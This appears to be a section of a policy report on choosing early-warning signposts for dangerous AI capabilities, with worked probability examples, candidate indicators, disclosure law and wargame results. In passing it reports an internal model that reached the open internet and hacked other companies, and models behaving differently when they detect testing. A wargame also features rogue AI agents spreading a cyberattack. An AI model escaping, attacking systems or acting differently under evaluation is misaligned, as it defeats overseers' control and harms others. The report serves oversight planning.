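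Agreeing on the events in advance also makes it easier to give a warning. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) found that analysts hold back warnings for fear of crying wolf, being wrong or annoying their superiors. With a signpost, analysts only have to report whether the event happened.

### Four tests of a good signpost

A good signpost appears early enough to leave time to complete the response. Flood defense planners likewise need to know that the sea is rising faster while there is still time to build. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) addresses this kind of monitoring for climate change.

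Outsiders should also be able to observe a signpost. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide who will monitor each one, because the best observer may work for another organization. Outsiders also need comparable measurements, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that there were no common standards for measuring how AI augments human capabilities.

A signpost should be hard to game and hard to misread. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. A single UN mission would have been genuine but unclear evidence of that change, and a workshop failed to find any one event that would settle whether it had happened. Signposts for technology were easier to find because planners could watch for demonstrations of new weapons and knew roughly how long armies take to turn a demonstration into equipment.

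Finally, planners must agree in advance on what to do when the signpost appears. Otherwise, they may learn that their assumption is failing and still carry on with the plan.

### How much a signpost should change a planner's mind

Suppose planners think there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability is close to becoming a defined engineering problem. A certain signpost appears 70% of the time when the transition is near and 20% of the time when it is not. In 100 such situations, the transition is near in ten, and the signpost appears in seven of those. It also appears in 18 of the other 90. When planners see it, the chance that the transition is near is therefore

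7 ÷ (7 + 18) = 28%.

Odds make it easier to combine several signposts. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each appearance multiplies the odds by 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5. A second independent signpost with the same error rates gives

(1 ÷ 9) × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 1.36,

which is a probability of 58%. If planners look for the second signpost and do not find it, they should multiply by 30 ÷ 80 instead, and the estimate falls to 13%.

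If preparing uses one unit of resources and averts a loss of five units when the transition is near, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the transition is near exceeds 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The planners should therefore wait at 10% and prepare at 28%. Over the 100 situations, preparing each time the signpost appears uses 25 units and averts a loss of 35, for a gain of ten. Waiting for both signposts raises the gain to 16 because it cuts false alarms from 18 to about four, but the planners then prepare in about five of the ten real cases instead of seven. If preparing averted a loss of 20 units, the threshold would be 5%, and the planners should prepare without waiting for any signpost.

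Correlated signposts add less because they partly repeat the same evidence. Suppose that half the time the second signpost copies the first, perhaps because both come from one company's announcement. Once the first has appeared, the second follows 85% of the time when the transition is near and 60% when it is not. The second signpost then raises the estimate from 28% to only 36%. If it always copied the first, it would not change the estimate.

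A long watch list also produces false alarms. With eight independent signposts of this kind, planners would see at least one signpost 83% of the time when no transition was near. If they waited for four of the eight, they would have a false alarm only 6% of the time and still catch 94% of real transitions. Real signposts are correlated, so this rule would perform worse in practice.

Nobody has measured these error rates for any AI signpost. The eight candidates below are this report's own proposals, except where a source suggests one. A single past case can show only that a signpost might have worked.

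### Forecasts, repeated results and explained failures

One signpost would be a series of correct forecasts about a dangerous ability, each made from small training runs and given to a government tester before the large run. If OpenAI had given a tester its forecast of GPT-4's training loss, the tester would have known more than six months before the public saw the model that this kind of scaling had become predictable. The main weakness is that a company could make 20 forecasts and reveal only the ten best, which would make it look far more skilled than it is, so it would have to give the tester all of them. A company could also forecast loss accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.

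When independent laboratories reach the same result, it is less likely to come from luck or a hidden quirk of one training run. Outside testers with access to several companies' models can check for this. In the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York both found the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs, more than three years before the uranium bomb became a defined engineering problem. In May 2026, AISI found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded its trend for hacking ability, about six months before it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network. But AI laboratories are seldom fully independent, and one may even train its model on another's outputs, which is called distillation.

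A team doing open research often cannot explain why its system fails, but once the problem becomes one of engineering, the team can list the causes and estimate how much work each will take to fix. In 1950, the hydrogen bomb's designers had calculations showing that their design would probably fail, and they had no remedy. By late 1951, they had a plan and a set of problems to work through. A tester could measure this change in AI development by tracking the share of failures in each evaluation whose causes the developers had listed beforehand. A rise from 40% to 90% would suggest that few unknowns remained.

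This signpost can mislead. In early 1944, Los Alamos could have produced a credible list of problems with its plutonium bomb, but it would have given far too little weight to the one that ruined the design. Outsiders would also need access to internal records to check this signpost, and a company could make its failures look well understood by using vague categories.

### Roadmaps, spending and cost

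A dated internal roadmap shows that a team believes it can schedule the work. Staff, inspectors and sometimes the public can see such a roadmap. OpenAI set dates for its automated research goals and announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Dario Amodei gave a looser timeline in a January 2026 statement quoted by IFP, saying that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation by itself.

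Roadmaps are easy to write, however. ITER's members had one in 2006, and the Army had one for Future Combat Systems. Planners should therefore count the milestones a team has met, as judged by someone outside the team.

Levin and Maas suggested watching for laboratories that suddenly seek far more money. How a laboratory divides its spending may be more informative than the total. A team exploring a problem runs many small, varied experiments, while a team with a plan puts most of its resources into a few large runs. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their computing among the stages of training, other research and commercial use.

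Outsiders might be able to check part of this from electricity use. IFP explains that large training runs tend to draw more power, with coordinated peaks, while serving customers can draw less power at a steadier rate. A company might be able to disguise one as the other. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest a related measure for governments: how long a country would need to redirect its computing in an emergency.

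By the end of 1942, American spending on several ways of separating uranium would have correctly signaled that the atomic bomb had become a defined engineering problem. The hydrogen bomb program in 1950 and Future Combat Systems in 2003 would have produced false alarms. With AI, even a correct signal would not show which abilities a large general training run will produce.

Testers can calculate the cost of a successful attack or experiment as

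cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

A $100 attempt that works 2% of the time costs $5,000 per success, and one that works 20% of the time costs $500. On AISI's hardest network, the cost of a run fell steeply between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the drop came too late to warn of the first success. An easier test would have given an earlier warning. On AISI's small network, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first. If each attempt cost the same, the cost per success halved, but ten attempts with each version are too few to be sure.

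A company can cut its prices to win customers, so testers should measure computing use as well as dollar cost. They also need tasks that models can sometimes complete, because the formula doesn't work when the success rate is zero.

### Silence and the spread of open models

Grabo says that the absence of something can be an indication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Anyone who reads a field's journals could notice a similar gap. Pat Fitch, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that "the one that goes quiet" to turn AI into practical advances could dominate the world economy.

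A lack of publications is informative only in a field that used to publish. Pruet and colleagues note that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before it appeared in the open literature. GCHQ's work was secret from the start, so there was no drop in publications for outsiders to notice.

AI companies have also published fairly little about their work for years. IFP points out that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that companies now disclose very little of this kind. A planner could still watch for a team that stops publishing on a particular subject, but it may have stopped only to file a patent or sell a product.

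The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is a signpost for how quickly a danger will spread, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from December, put the gap on general benchmarks at about three months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so a gap of six to seven months would mean an open-weight equivalent in March or early April 2027.

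IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months and notes that Chinese models have historically been open. It also says that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 4.6 (10^(8/12)) in eight months.

A short lag between the first developer to reach a capability and the next suggests that many teams know how to build it, but theft or distillation can also shorten the lag. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. Open-weight developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

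### Choosing among the candidates

The candidates differ most in who can see them and how easily a company can influence them:

| Signpost | Comes early | Outsiders can see it | Hard to game | A decision it could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advance forecasts | Yes | If companies deposit them | Fairly, if all are deposited | Begin slow safeguards |
| Same result at several laboratories | Partly | Yes, through testers | Yes | Build harder tests |
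| Failures listed and budgeted | Yes | Only with access | No | Send in outside reviewers |
| Roadmap milestones met | Yes | Partly | If outsiders judge them | Set a deadline for safeguards |
| Spending moves to scale | Partly | Partly | Partly | Ask the company to explain |
| Falling cost per success | On easier tests | Yes, through testers | Fairly | Restrict access to the model |
| Silence in publication | Sometimes | Yes | No | Ask questions in private |
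| Shorter open-weight lag | For spread only | Yes | Fairly | Strengthen public defenses |

A company's roadmaps, spending and decisions to stop publishing all depend on what it believes. If it thinks it has found a route to a capability, it may write a schedule, commit its money and stop publishing at about the same time, even if it is wrong. Planners should therefore count these three as little more than one signpost.

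Forecasts, repeated results and cost per success depend more on how the technology performs. They would make the best core of a watch list because they are less likely to all give the same false alarm. Lists of explained failures could be even more useful, but only if an outside reviewer can examine them.

### Secrecy, gaming and competitors

AI companies often hold the most useful evidence. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make major scientific discoveries possible inside a data center that outsiders can barely observe. They warn that traditional indicators could weaken, though new ones might emerge. If a company's internal model is three months ahead of the models outsiders can test, a seven-month warning shrinks to four months.

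Current laws fill only part of this gap. IFP says that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use was involved. IFP also proposes placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's center for testing AI, inside the companies. They could check a roadmap or a list of failures without publishing it.

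Any signpost that triggers a major response gives someone a reason to influence it. Dewar and colleagues compare false signals to a bank robber waving an unloaded gun. A company that wants to avoid restrictions might split a large training run into smaller ones, while a company seeking investment might exaggerate its progress. Planners can reduce the problem by choosing evidence that is hard to fake and having outsiders collect it. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, so planners should not rely on test scores alone.

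Published signposts could also guide competitors. A list of failures that a leading laboratory has learned to fix would show others where to look, and news that two laboratories had solved a problem would show that a solution exists. IFP thinks the risk is manageable for general technical measurements because most leading companies in the United States and China probably know them already. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about.

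A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of signposts and the planned responses, and give sensitive readings to the government in confidence. The public would then have to trust the government's word on whether a signpost had appeared.

### From a signpost to a decision

RAND has tested how officials might respond to such events in its Day After exercises. In each two-hour game, 10 to 16 people discuss an AI crisis, often playing senior officials who advise the US president. RAND designs every scenario to be both a crisis and a signpost on the way to more advanced AI.

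*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game scenario that begins with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week into the scenario, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. Players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so far. Players wanted a way to analyze AI systems quickly, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis.

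*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario whose events resemble the roadmap and spending signposts. Players first heard that China had started a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who expected AGI to give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted the response to bypass the government's usual procedures.

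The games show what players wanted, which may differ from what would work. They still suggest that officials who have not agreed on what a signpost means will spend the start of a crisis arguing about it. A crisis is itself a poor signpost because it comes too late. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents were already damaging economies and armed forces by the time players knew what had happened.

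IFP's proposal would settle more of the argument in advance. CAISI would consult companies and outside experts, then write guidelines on which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and what should happen if one crosses a threshold. The main response would be to move researchers and computing power into safety work, public defenses or wider use of existing AI. IFP's example thresholds include AI developing an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and models improving faster than a set rate. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now, and sees most of their value in planning for what happens after a threshold is crossed.

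A threshold like the one for encryption would show that a danger had already arrived, so preparation should start at earlier signposts. With the error rates in the example above, one signpost raises the probability to 28%, enough to justify a measure that averts harm worth five times its cost, such as drafting the plan for moving researchers and computing. A second independent signpost raises it to 58%, enough to justify a measure that averts harm worth only twice its cost, such as carrying out part of the plan.

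Each step also needs people who can carry it out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* found no existing resource that systematically matches a wide range of AI scenarios to the capabilities a government would need. The paper describes a British assessment that tests the whole government's ability to respond to emergencies. A similar assessment for AI could check whether every signpost has an agency, a budget and trained staff assigned to it.

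### Whether there is time to act

The fourth premise is that reading the evidence leaves time to act. Dewar and colleagues offer a simple test of this for each action. Planners first ask whether they will get any warning that an assumption is failing. If they expect a warning, they ask whether it will come early enough to complete the action. If they expect none, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. If the answer to either timing question is no, they should consider starting now.

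A correct warning can still come too late. In 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

The recent record gives rough figures for AI:

| Action | Time it took or needs | Warning in a comparable case | Can it wait for a signpost? |
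|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to a model's hacking abilities | 27 days or less, for Astra | About 7 months | Yes |
| Building a hard test network | 5 months | About 7 months | Barely |
| Safeguards as slow as Anthropic's biological protections | 20 months | About 7 months | No |
| Most safety measures for automated research | Over 2 years, by Clymer and colleagues' estimate | About 15 months until OpenAI's target date | No |

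The seven-month figure comes from one case, and an earlier signpost would have given more time. OpenAI warned about its models' fast-rising hacking scores in December 2025, about 11 months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network. That lead time is still much shorter than 20 months.

The fourth premise therefore holds only for quick measures. Waiting for a second signpost leaves even less time to act. If it appears three months after the first, only four months of a seven-month warning remain.

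Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. For slow safeguards, planners would need to do part of the work as a hedge before any signpost appears. If a safeguard takes 20 months and they expect seven months' warning, they need to finish 13 months of work before the warning comes. They could begin with the cheap stages, such as design, hiring and legal authority, and leave the expensive ones until a signpost appears, provided those can be finished in seven months.
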